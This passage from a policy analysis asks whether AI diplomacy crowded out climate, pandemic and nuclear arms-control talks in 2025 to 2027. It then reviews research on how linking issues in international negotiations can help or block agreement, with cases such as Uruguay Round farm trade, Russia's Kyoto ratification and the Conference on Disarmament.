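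| Subject | Johannesburg, 2025 | Miami, 2026 | Manchester, 2027 (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Tied to development and ethics | A working group to promote innovation | A proposed compact on human control and safety checks |
| Climate | Climate finance and energy transitions | Dropped; energy supply kept | Named with AI in the prime minister's article |
| Debt | A central priority | Missing from the themes, but part of the finance work | A promised "new deal" |

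Across the three years, climate's place on the agenda varies with the host government much more than with AI, which is present every time. The comparison is small, and the last column contains only plans. Hosts promise more than they deliver, and Britain could still let climate slip in autumn 2027 if the AI compact takes all of Burnham's time. That would be a reason to say that AI displaced climate, which nobody could fairly say about Miami.

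### COP31 and the fossil-fuel dispute

COP31 is the most prominent climate failure since AI diplomacy began. Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the conference, proposed a broad political text called the Antalya Pact. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained instead about the lack of progress on climate finance and on a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation.

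At COP30 in Belém in 2025, countries failed to agree to include a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels in the final decision. Brazil, which led the conference, then launched a voluntary one. At COP31 in Antalya a year later, the EU and some small island and least developed countries asked for the roadmap again. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the EU threatened to walk out and claimed the support of 130 countries, while groups that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support the request.

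Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, blame the EU. Officials from the Turkish presidency gave a similar account of the last stage. According to Hürriyet Daily News, they said that Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to the text on trade. The EU said it couldn't support a text that ignored the role of fossil fuels in climate change and weakened earlier commitments. The accounts agree on what the argument was about but not on who was unreasonable.

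Lack of attention would probably have caused failures on technical subjects, such as rules for a fund's board, which ministers tend to neglect. At Antalya, delegates succeeded on those subjects. They moved the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement, extended work on helping workers through the energy transition by three years, and agreed on guidance for carbon markets. They failed on the pact, which had more ministerial attention than anything else at the conference.

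Poor organisation made the ending worse. According to Chatterjee and Kung, delegates saw no new texts between Thursday 19 November and the early hours of Sunday, several groups of developing countries went unconsulted in that time, and organisers worried that too few delegations would remain to take decisions. Negotiating time ran short because the conference overran, and AI had no visible part in this.

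The withdrawal of the United States better explains some of the difficulty. Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a year later he withdrew it from 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention. Without the largest economy, the remaining rich countries would have to pay more to reach any finance target, which gives them a reason to resist one. The US withdrawal doesn't explain the dispute over fossil fuels, where the main opponents were the EU and the Arab group.

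The Paris Call signing on 9 November does suggest a small overlap, because COP31 opened the same day and France had to organise the signing while taking part in the conference. But Macron's office and the French environment ministry have different staff, and the collapse came 13 days later over wording that the EU had wanted since Belém.

### Pandemic talks

The dispute over sharing pathogens and benefits that first delayed the PABS annex was already holding up the Pandemic Agreement before AI diplomacy took up much time. In an account reported by Health Policy Watch in September 2026, Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the original talks, named wars and the American withdrawal from WHO as the outside pressures on them.

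Amprou also described a way in which AI could still do harm. She warned that long negotiations lose the diplomats and public health experts who were there at the start. Some will retire and others will change jobs, and AI now offers many new jobs in foreign ministries and international organisations. A researcher could test for this by checking the participant lists of AI meetings for former PABS delegates. If many experienced delegates had moved to AI while talks on the annex were still going on, that would be a form of crowding out that a count of meetings would miss.

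The risk is greatest for countries with the fewest experts. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, told the same podcast that some delegations to the pandemic talks had 20 to 25 experts, while African countries might have one or two. The 47 countries of WHO's African region made up for this by pooling expertise and speaking as a group, so their shared position might survive if one member lost its expert to an AI post.

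The UN calendar offers no evidence that AI displaced pandemics. In September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, General Assembly members decided to hold a high-level meeting on pandemics in 2026. Three years later the meeting was still on the programme for September, as WHO noted when that month's round of talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) ended. September is the Assembly's busiest month, so its meeting slots are valuable, and governments kept this one for pandemics.

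Pandemics lost their place at the G20 when the United States, unlike earlier hosts, scheduled no separate meetings on health. By then the American government had already left WHO and closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, which ran many health programmes. It seems to have been reducing its work on global health everywhere, whether or not the same meetings covered AI.

### New START and the nuclear review

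New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit, but its end had been coming for years.

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in full in 2021, so they needed a new agreement to replace it. They opened talks on strategic stability that summer, but the United States broke them off when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and later refused the Biden administration's offer to discuss nuclear limits separately from the war. All of this except the refusal happened before the Bletchley summit, and AI played no part in any of it.

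Arms control also stalled because of China. Trump's first administration wanted a treaty that included China's growing arsenal, and China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. More American negotiators couldn't have changed China's reasoning.

The US State Department's arms-control bureau led a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023, five days before Russia suspended New START. The same officials might otherwise have worked on a successor treaty, but Russia wasn't willing to negotiate one, so AI probably filled a gap left by other diplomacy. If Russia agrees to talk again, the bureau will have to decide whether to move them back to arms control, and the two subjects could then compete for staff.

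The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 broke down over Iran, a few months after the American and Israeli attack. The 2022 conference had failed over a Russian-occupied nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and the 2015 conference, eight years before the first AI summit, over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Three consecutive failures over different disputes suggest that the consensus rule and relations between the nuclear powers matter much more than other demands on diplomats' time.

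COVID-19 visibly disrupted arms control and climate diplomacy. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the virus and never resumed them. NPT members postponed a review conference from 2020 to 2022, and the UNFCCC moved COP26 from 2020 to 2021. Travel restrictions caused these delays, not competition for diplomats' attention. AI's rise has caused no comparable disruption to the large conferences of 2026, all of which met as planned.

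### What officials say, and where the money has gone

The officials who publicly explained these failures gave other causes. Amprou blamed wars and the American withdrawal. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, expressed "deep disappointment" after COP31 and said there was scope to improve, modernise and reform the process. The Turkish presidency pointed to the EU and the Arab group.

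Climate diplomats' silence about AI is only moderate evidence that it hasn't displaced climate diplomacy. They can see a rival's objection, but they can't tell when a minister would have called had she not been at an AI summit. They also have little reason to complain about a subject their own governments are promoting. Still, they often complain in public about money, visas and badly run meetings, so they would probably mention competition from AI if they felt it strongly.

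There is not much more evidence that AI has brought resources to climate, pandemics or arms control. Britain's latest budget gave £500 million to testing advanced AI, to AI-based cyber defences and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in an earlier spending review. The money is new and will help pay for the safety checks that Burnham wants to offer the G20, but it goes to AI and cyber security, so climate negotiators and health attachés would gain little from it.

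The Bridgetown summit could lead AI to compete more directly with climate adaptation for funding. Its final document called for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Some of the same funders are under pressure to pay for adaptation. The summit ended one day after delegates left Antalya without a decision on the $120 billion target. A development bank with a fixed budget may have to choose between a regional pool of chips and a sea wall. AI and adaptation need not compete if AI attracts technology companies and foundations that have never paid for sea walls.

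Crowding out would be easiest to find in a country like Barbados. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, has been one of the best-known advocates of climate finance since 2022, when she proposed changes to development lending that became known as the Bridgetown Initiative. Her government has few diplomats, and in November 2026 it hosted an international AI summit in the same fortnight that COP31 was ending. Some foreign ministry staff presumably did less climate work that month. But Mottley made similar arguments about AI and climate, that developing countries should have the means to act on their own terms, so hosting the summit may have gained her an audience for both.

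November 2027 will be a harder test of whether AI displaces climate than any month so far. COP32 is due to run from 8 to 19 November in Addis Ababa. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives 27 and 28 November for the G20, and Guterres's deadline for a global AI framework falls in the same week. If COP32 runs over by two days, as COP31 did, the G20 will start six days after it ends. Burnham plans to chair a cabinet committee on AI and has left his foreign secretary to lead on debt. Britain's climate negotiators will need decisions from the prime minister while he is trying to close an AI agreement, and smaller countries in the G20's wider circle will need the same few officials for both sets of talks.

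## How can linking issues make agreement easier?

When two sets of talks need the same few officials, they compete for those officials' time. But the officials are also well placed to trade a concession in one set of talks for a concession in the other. Researchers have studied such trades since the 1970s, mostly in talks on tariffs, military alliances and the environment. Linking issues seems to help most when governments care about different issues and settle them all in one decision. However, the statistical evidence comes from few cases, almost none of which resemble talks on AI.

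### A trade between two states

Suppose states A and B are considering two agreements. Under agreement X, B would let in A's farm products. A would gain 5 and B's government would lose 2, mainly in farmers' votes. Under agreement Y, A would let in B's cars. B would gain 5 and A's government would lose 2. B would refuse X if it were offered alone, and A would likewise refuse Y. If they sign both, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3.

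Talks also take time and money. If each state gains 3 from the package and spends the equivalent of 1 negotiating it, its net gain is 2. If each spends 3, neither gains anything, and if each spends more, both would be better off without the talks.

| Agreement | A's result | B's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Y alone | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| X and Y together | +3 | +3 | Both sign |
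| Package, talks cost each state 1 | +2 | +2 | Both sign |
| Package, talks cost each state 3 | 0 | 0 | Neither gains |
| Package, talks cost A 1 and B 4 | +2 | −1 | B refuses |

The last row describes a large state, A, negotiating with a small one, B. The package is still worth 1 to the two states together, but B has few diplomats and finds the talks too expensive. A could make the deal possible by paying between 1 and 2 of B's costs, and the UN trust fund for climate delegates gives small countries similar help. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) models governments voting on whether to link two negotiations before either begins. In such a vote, B would keep the talks separate, even though linking them would produce a joint gain.

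The trade works because each state gains more on one issue than it loses on the other. If B lost 5 on X instead of 2, and A lost 5 on Y, neither would gain from the package. James Sebenius argued more generally in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can create room for an agreement or remove it.

### Payments, supporters and enforcement

A could also get X without linkage by paying B between 2 and 5. In a 1979 article, Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett treated linkage as a substitute for such *side payments*. When an agreement benefits some countries more than others, adding a second issue can even out the gains without any government sending cash abroad, which voters may resent.

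In practice the two methods overlap. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) describes how American diplomats tried to persuade other countries to take in detainees from the Guantánamo Bay prison. They offered Slovenia a meeting with President Obama, though that exchange never happened, and offered Kiribati incentives worth millions of dollars. Yemen's president asked how many dollars the United States would bring, so the two governments then had to negotiate a price as well.

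Linking issues can also build domestic support for an agreement. A government may want an agreement but fear opposition from a group that would lose from it, and adding a second issue can bring in another group that would gain. The United States has long combined issues in trade talks for this reason, according to Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics.

Linkage may also help governments keep their promises. Suppose a state could gain 4 at once by breaking a trade deal but would lose 10 later, when its partners retaliated. It keeps the deal, with 6 to spare. By breaking a climate deal it could gain 7 at once and would lose only 3 later, so it breaks that one. Now suppose its partners threaten to end both deals if it breaks either. It would then gain 11 and lose 13 by breaking both, and gain less for the same loss by breaking only one, so it keeps both. The spare 6 from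 the trade deal covers the shortfall of 4 on the climate deal. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) extends the idea to domestic politics, where a government that breaks a promise abroad can lose cooperation at home.

Whether linking issues helps enforce agreements depends on how the issues relate to each other. Suppose two agreements do much the same job, so that either alone is worth 7 to a country and both together are worth 10. The country loses 3 if one agreement ends and 10 if both do, so a threat to end both is much stronger than two separate threats. If each agreement is nearly useless without the other, with one alone worth 2 and both worth 10, the country already loses 8 when either ends, so a threat to end both adds little. The same paper concludes that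 linkage helps cooperation when issues are substitutes and can hinder it when they are complements.

### Tactical and substantive links

The package of farm products and cars is a tactical linkage, since neither subject affects the other. Either government could drop the link as soon as it stopped being useful. Ernst Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980) contrasts such bargains with substantive links, which officials make because they have come to see two problems as connected. A substantive link should last longer, because separating the issues would leave part of the problem unsolved. It is also harder to undo when talks on one issue stall.

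Most of the statistical evidence concerns tactical links. To show that a government linked issues as a bargaining move, a researcher needs issues that the government could have negotiated separately. Poast doubts that shipping, fishing and drilling rights in the UN's law of the sea talks meet this test. Trade and military alliances do, because governments usually negotiate them separately.

### Farm trade with Japan and the European Union

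Agriculture is a hard test for linkage because farmers in rich countries are well organised. In 1998 farm tariffs still averaged over 40 per cent, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for industrial goods. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined US efforts to open the Japanese and European farm markets between 1970 and 1999 and found that both markets opened more when governments tied farm talks to talks on industrial goods.

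An earlier version, Davis (2001), *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, describes the study's design and reports the size of the effects. Davis analysed 153 cases with Japan and 114 with the EU, counting each product in each negotiation as one case, such as beef in the bilateral talks of the early 1980s. Davis classified each outcome as no market opening, a minor opening or a major opening, and scored the strength of the link from zero, for talks on farm goods alone, to three, for talks in which governments had to accept or reject everything together. The analysis also controlled for American threats, budget pressure, economic growth and domestic politics.

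| Change in the negotiation | Effect on the chance of major opening, Japan | Effect on the chance of major opening, EU |
|---|---|---|
| From no link to the strongest link with other sectors | +70 points | +41 points |
| A trade panel rules that the policy breaks the rules | +66 points | No clear effect |
| A formal trade complaint, settled in early consultations | No clear effect | +24 points |
| From no US threat to the strongest | +38 points | No clear effect |

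The strongest links came in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, from 1986 to 1994. More than a hundred countries negotiated on industrial goods, services and agriculture as a "single undertaking". Several events convinced governments that the link was real. Latin American countries walked out of a meeting in Brussels in 1990, refusing to negotiate on anything without a serious offer on farm trade. A year later the head of the trade organisation, Arthur Dunkel, put every subject into a single draft. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged its government to be more flexible on farming. In 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports.

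Packages with weaker links between issues achieved less. Governments also called the Tokyo Round of the 1970s a single undertaking, but it ended in ten agreements, and countries could choose which to join. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific economies in 1998, ministers discussed many sectors but let each country set its own pace. Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses stayed largely silent because they had nothing at stake. Putting subjects on one agenda therefore seems to do little unless governments also make each result depend on the others.

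The 267 cases give less evidence than one might expect from so many. About 21 of the Japan cases and 26 of the EU cases come from the Uruguay Round, so anything else unusual about those years could account for part of the effect. The EU, for example, was also reforming its farm policy in the early 1990s. The accounts of business lobbying help because they show how the link worked, which a correlation can't show.

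### Alliance talks that failed

Researchers who study only signed treaties can't tell whether linkage helped governments reach them. They also need to study failed talks, which rarely leave a document behind. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances in Europe. The full list, including successful attempts, covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 (41 per cent) failed.

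Poast estimates that between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for missing offers, Poast put the effect at no more than 23 points.

Trade offers between 1815 and 1859 seem to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points, although Poast warns that the sample is small. Adding an issue helps only if the other side wants what is offered, and before Britain and France signed a free-trade treaty in 1860, many governments saw little value in open trade and suspected British motives for promoting it. In 1816, for example, Spain asked for British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain wanted Spain to open those colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

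Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included such an offer, 12 of trade and eight of aid, so the estimates for both periods depend on just 12 trade offers. Poast takes this rarity as a sign that attempting linkage has downsides for governments. The political scientist James Morrow had suggested one in 1992, that an offer on a second issue can make a government look weak on the first.

### Would they have agreed anyway?

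A more basic objection from sceptics is that governments add a second issue only when they already expect to agree on the first. If so, linked talks would succeed more often than unlinked ones even if linking had no effect.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that friendly governments succeed in 80 per cent of their talks and unfriendly ones in 40 per cent, whether or not they add an issue. If friendly governments hold eight in ten of the linked talks but only three in ten of the others, 72 per cent of linked talks will succeed, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. Linkage will appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

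*Matching* can remove this kind of error. The researcher pairs each linked negotiation with an unlinked one that was similar in other ways and compares the results. In the example, friendly pairs would succeed 80 per cent of the time with or without a link, so the false effect would disappear. Poast matched the talks before 1860 on features such as the size of the smallest army, the number of states, whether they shared borders, whether a major crisis was near, and whether the same group had negotiated before.

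Matching can correct only for factors the researcher has recorded. Unrecorded trust between two foreign ministers, for example, may have made their talks more likely both to include a trade offer and to succeed, which would make linkage look more useful than it is. Linkage will look less useful than it is if governments add a second issue only when talks are going badly. Matching weakens the sceptics' objection, but with so few offers it can't settle the question.

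### Russia, Kyoto and the World Trade Organization

The same doubt applies to one of the best-documented trades between two issue areas. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could enter into force only if Russia ratified it. Russia had signed in 1999 and began ratification in early 2002, but then sent contradictory signals for two years (Dall'Olio 2004).

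Russia also wanted to join the WTO and needed the EU's consent. In January 2004 the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen told a hearing in the German parliament that one could see WTO entry and Kyoto as "a political package", according to DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004). On 21 May the EU and Russia signed a deal that ended six years of talks on Russia's entry. The EU dropped its demand that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia promised to move ahead with Kyoto, as AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported. The Russian government sent the protocol to parliament on 7 October. After years of delay, parliament passed it within weeks, according to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support*, and it entered into force in February 2005.

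President Vladimir Putin was ambiguous about whether the two issues were linked. At the summit he said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this could only help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) presented this as a link, while Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* reported him as saying the issues were not linked. The Moscow economist Mikhail Delyagin said that Russia had paid for its WTO entry, according to Frontline's *A new beginning*.

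The strongest reason to doubt that the trade was needed is that Kyoto may have cost Russia nothing. Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the protocol limited Russia's emissions to their 1990 level, when its old factories had released about twice as much as in 2004, so Russia could sell the unused part of its quota for billions of dollars. In the terms of the two-state example, the protocol might already have been worth something to Russia, and the EU may have made a concession for a signature that it would have received anyway.

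The Carnegie article also described Kyoto as a valuable bargaining chip for winning better WTO terms. A government that wanted to ratify could still gain by waiting until it was offered something in return, and Russia's long hesitation followed by a quick vote fits this explanation. But Putin said some officials still worried about the protocol's obligations, so ratification may have been politically difficult at home. The deal with the EU probably affected when Russia ratified more than whether it did. Russia had to wait much longer for WTO membership, until 2012, because it also had to satisfy the other members.

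### Keeping and extending treaties

Linking issues may help governments keep a treaty as well as sign it. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought, such as Poland between the world wars. Rivals often invade these states, so allies have good reason to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions had fewer violations by their allies, fewer invasions and occupations, and fewer attacks by third parties than other buffer states.

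Poast concludes that if linkage works for such vulnerable countries, it should work almost anywhere. This is plausible but depends on the same assumption as the alliance study. Allies that cared more about a buffer state may have been more willing both to trade with it and to defend it.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* offers broader evidence, covering 647 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015. The researchers counted 28 types of provision that restrict trade and 20 that free it, then looked at how often members amended each treaty and how many countries joined later. Each extra restrictive provision was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more new members, after allowing for the treaty's length and age. Provisions that free trade had no clear relationship with either.

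The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how such restrictions can work. It bans imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Some companies that had lobbied against the protocol later developed profitable substitutes and asked governments to tighten it. Similarly, members of an Atlantic tuna agreement restricted imports of tuna caught by ships from non-member countries, and the ships' owners pressed the governments of countries such as Belize, Honduras and Panama to join.

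The researchers also checked a sample of 183 amendments and judged that about 60 per cent clearly improved environmental governance and another 30 per cent probably did. In treaties without a formal amendment procedure, however, trade restrictions were not associated with an increase. The study covers only treaties that governments had already agreed, so it shows how linkage may help a treaty to grow, but not whether trade provisions make governments more likely to sign one.

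### Packages inside one agreement

Climate negotiators often try to add or remove issues. *To Link or Not to Link?* (McKibben 2014) examines when states do this, using recordings of the UN climate conferences in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009. States tried to add an issue in about 21 per cent of the cases and to remove one in about 11 per cent (McKibben, *Web Appendix*). In Copenhagen, Sierra Leone wanted to bring in forest law and the timber trade, while Brazil wanted to leave carbon capture for later conferences.

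McKibben also estimated how much room each agenda left for trades, by comparing states' positions and how firmly they defended them. When there was more room, poor countries at high risk from climate change were less likely to propose new issues, and large emitters were more likely to try to remove issues. One interpretation is that the vulnerable countries already had enough to trade with, while the emitters wanted to prevent a package under which they would pay the most.

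It also matters whether governments trade within one text or between separate ones. The most direct comparison is *Levels of Linkage*, which uses data on 70 EU legislative proposals and 146 interviews with national representatives. Governments reached consensus on 58 of the proposals, although the rules required it for only 25. A proposal with a lot of room for trades between its own clauses was about 2.5 times as likely to reach consensus as one with little. Opportunities to trade support across separate proposals had no clear effect. These estimates are rough because only 12 proposals failed to reach consensus.

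The interviews suggest why trades between separate texts are difficult. A trade ministry gains little when its negotiator gives way to help the environment ministry with another text. Governments also vote on the texts at different times, so a government that gets its way first has less reason to return the favour. One representative called political support "a currency which is easily devalued". Representatives also described such trades as a way to block proposals, as when Germany helped Britain to stop a directive on temporary workers in 2005.

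When one text covers several issues, each government can weigh its gains against its losses before it votes. In the EU's talks on opening up trade in services, countries that wanted more competition accepted a weaker legal principle. In return, more protective countries let the European Commission check national laws for barriers to trade. Negotiators can also make a bargain possible by splitting a dispute into parts. In talks on chemicals, governments disagreed over whether companies must replace dangerous substances or could just control the risks. The country chairing the talks split the question, so that companies had to replace the most toxic substances but could control the risks of others.

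The UN climate talks offer less protection against broken promises than the EU does, and their results are more mixed. Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, traced 25 linkages in the talks that produced the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. Negotiators built package deals only when there were gains to trade, capable leadership and a process the parties accepted as legitimate. Even then, they spent more time and effort than necessary.

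### How far the results apply to AI

None of these studies covers AI, and the strongest estimates come from the talks least like AI negotiations. The alliance negotiations Poast studied involved two to five states, whereas delegations from more than 160 countries attended the UN's AI Dialogue. The farm talks Davis studied were about tariffs and quotas, and exporters could estimate how these would affect their sales. A government can't make a similar estimate for a rule requiring companies to test their most advanced AI models before release, so it will find it harder to judge what the rule is worth in a deal.

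Companies might still lobby for a package deal, as Japan's exporters did. If common safety rules also gave AI developers access to more foreign markets, some developers would have a reason to support the rules. Developers that already sell everywhere would have less reason to, and might lobby against the package.

Linking issues can help enforce an agreement only if partners notice when a state breaks its promises. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of banned chemicals, but a company can copy a trained AI model without sending anything through a port. Computer chips are physical goods, so governments could restrict trade in chips with countries outside an AI agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in chemicals. But a few countries make most advanced chips, and this rule would work only if they joined.

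The climate and EU studies are more relevant, because AI talks also involve many states with unequal resources and different priorities. They suggest putting the trade inside one text. The proposals at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 could form such a package by combining human control over the most advanced models with shared computing power for poorer countries. The first would benefit countries that fear losing control of AI, and the second would benefit countries that lack computing power. The United States and China might see drawbacks in both parts, in which case the package would have to include something they want. A trade between an AI text and a climate text would be harder, because digital ministries usually handle AI and environment ministries usually handle climate.

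Negotiators may also have too little time for a large package. Davis's clearest examples of successful linkage come from the Uruguay Round, which took more than seven years. Guterres has asked governments to develop a global framework for AI within a year.

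## When does linking issues block agreement?

Governments link issues so that none of them can take what it wants and leave the rest. In the Uruguay Round, linking issues helped persuade Japan's government to give way on rice. But when every part of a deal depends on the others, a dispute over one part blocks even the parts that nobody opposes. A package also gives more governments something to object to, takes longer to negotiate, and often relies on promises that nobody can enforce.

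### Holding an issue hostage

Under the consensus rule, a government can block a text it doesn't object to in order to win a concession on another issue. *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn 2025) describes how India did this at the WTO. In 2013, ministers meeting in Bali agreed to simplify customs procedures and also reached a deal on subsidised public food stocks. The next year, India refused to join the consensus on the final customs text until other members reopened the food stocks deal. They agreed and revised the deal.

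India tried again in Abu Dhabi in 2024, blocking a plan for two more years of farm talks because it wanted a decision on the same subsidies, but this time it won nothing. This may be because the other members had less to lose. The plan would have created no new rules, while the customs agreement was worth a lot to traders. Wolfe and Ungphakorn sharply criticize India, whose government defends the stocks as a way to feed poor people.

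A government can also use a procedural question to block agreement. Russia held up the CCW conference in November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). After Iran deadlocked the NPT review, Goodman concluded that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if members can't ignore them.

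### More issues, more vetoes

A package deal can fail even if no party blocks one issue to win concessions on another. Suppose the package covers five issues, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding a veto. The chance that none is vetoed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Negotiating the five agreements separately wouldn't improve the chance of completing all of them, but governments could still complete some when others failed. They would complete four on average. With a package, they would complete all five about a third of the time and otherwise none, an average of 1.6.

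In a large forum, 80 per cent may be too high. If each member has a one per cent chance of objecting to an issue, and members decide independently, the issue gets through 52 per cent of the time in a body of 65 members and 19 per cent of the time in the WTO, which has 166.

This calculation leaves out the gains from trade that linkage is meant to create. Both governments signed the package of farm products and cars, for example, although each would have vetoed one half of it on its own. If linking raised each issue's chance from 80 to 95 per cent, all five would get through 77 per cent of the time. Each issue's chance would have to reach about 96 per cent for the package to match the 80 per cent chance of a single unlinked issue.

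The calculation also assumes that the objections are independent. If they all come from one government, which blocks either everything or nothing, the package has an 80 per cent chance of being agreed. In that case, one concession to that government might settle the whole deal.

### Time spent on interactions

A change to one issue may upset the balance that negotiators have struck on another. The number of pairs of issues grows much faster than the number of issues, and five issues form ten pairs. The table assumes, for illustration, that each issue takes four meeting days and each pair takes one.

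| Issues in the package | Pairs that may interact | Meeting days | Chance that no issue meets a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 45 | 85 | 11% |
| 20 | 190 | 270 | 1% |

Many pairs don't interact, and a large delegation can work on several at once, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. But even a small drafting point can depend on the rest of a deal. Ramakrishnan reports that in the PABS talks of September 2026, most developed countries wanted to define pathogens with pandemic potential as "including" those on a list, while many developing countries wanted "comprised of". "Including" would widen the duty to share pathogens, so a government can't judge the wording without knowing what benefits it would get in return.

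Trades between subjects also need ministers, who often leave conferences early. Cameroon's government, which hosted the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, later observed that most ministers at this conference and the three before it left after about two days, before the decisions began. Cameroon's trade minister said that members ran out of time, but Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) treats this partly as an excuse, arguing that deadlocked meetings usually run out of time.

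### Promises without enforcement

A trade loses value when one side doubts that the other will deliver. If a government loses 2 units of value by making a concession and gains 5 if the other side keeps its promise, it benefits on average only if the chance of the promise being kept is above 40 per cent. Below that, the government does better by refusing, even though both sides would gain if they kept their promises.

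Linked deals are hardest to reach when one side has to deliver first. A country that shares a virus sample gives up its bargaining power at once, but may not need vaccines until years later. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Indonesia raised a similar worry in the talks on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), asking how anyone could enforce terms on anonymous users of the system, according to Health Policy Watch's *Powerful WHO Members Hint at Delay in Pandemic Talks*.

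Governments could in theory enforce a promise on one issue by threatening to retaliate on another. The evidence that they do so is mixed. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, cites work by Tomz that found little evidence that creditors get debts repaid by threatening a debtor's trade.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members and decides by consensus, even on which subjects to negotiate each year. It has produced no treaty since the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. India blocked even that text in the conference because it wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

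Members have since argued mainly about four subjects:

- a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons
- nuclear disarmament
- preventing an arms race in outer space
- guarantees that nuclear-armed states will not use nuclear weapons against states without them

Western governments prioritized fissile material, while the Group of 21, a bloc of mostly non-aligned states that includes Pakistan, prioritized nuclear disarmament. For some years, China wanted talks on outer space to run alongside any talks on fissile material. Each side could refuse to start talks on another's subject until the others agreed to start talks on its own.

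On 29 May 2009 members broke the deadlock with a package that covered all four subjects and included negotiations on fissile material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Here We Go Again* (2010), they then spent much of the year on procedural disputes, and in January 2010 Pakistan blocked the new agenda. The conference settles its work year by year, so a government that has accepted a package gets another chance to object every January.

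Pakistan has less fissile material than India, and a ban that covered only new production would make that gap permanent. In March 2012 it blocked a Conference on Disarmament programme with four working groups, one of which would have explored elements of a fissile-material treaty. According to Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again*, Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, said he could not accept talks that did not clearly cover the reduction of existing stocks. UN Geneva (2012) reports that Pakistan also asked why the conference would not treat all four subjects equally.

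The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, complained that members were using the consensus rule as a "de facto veto power". Akram replied, in a speech Dawn also reported, that Pakistan was not the cause, because members had no consensus on the other three subjects either. He had a point, as some observers told Swissinfo that many states, including the big nuclear powers, were happy with the stagnation (*Geneva arms control talks limp on*, 2012). In February 2024 Pakistan blocked a programme that India had proposed, even though the programme left out the fissile-material treaty, according to Top Indian News' *Pakistan thwarts consensus at Geneva, blocks India's proposed disarmament program* (2024). That outlet presents the Indian side, but the episode suggests that separating the subjects would not have been enough to reach agreement.

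Linkage therefore explains only part of the deadlock. It probably did most harm before 2009, when governments refused talks on one subject unless they got talks on another. After 2009 the main obstacle was Pakistan's belief that a particular treaty would leave it weaker, and the package offered nothing to make up for this. Pakistan might have valued the same access to civilian nuclear trade that supplier countries had granted India in 2008, but that was not on the conference's agenda.

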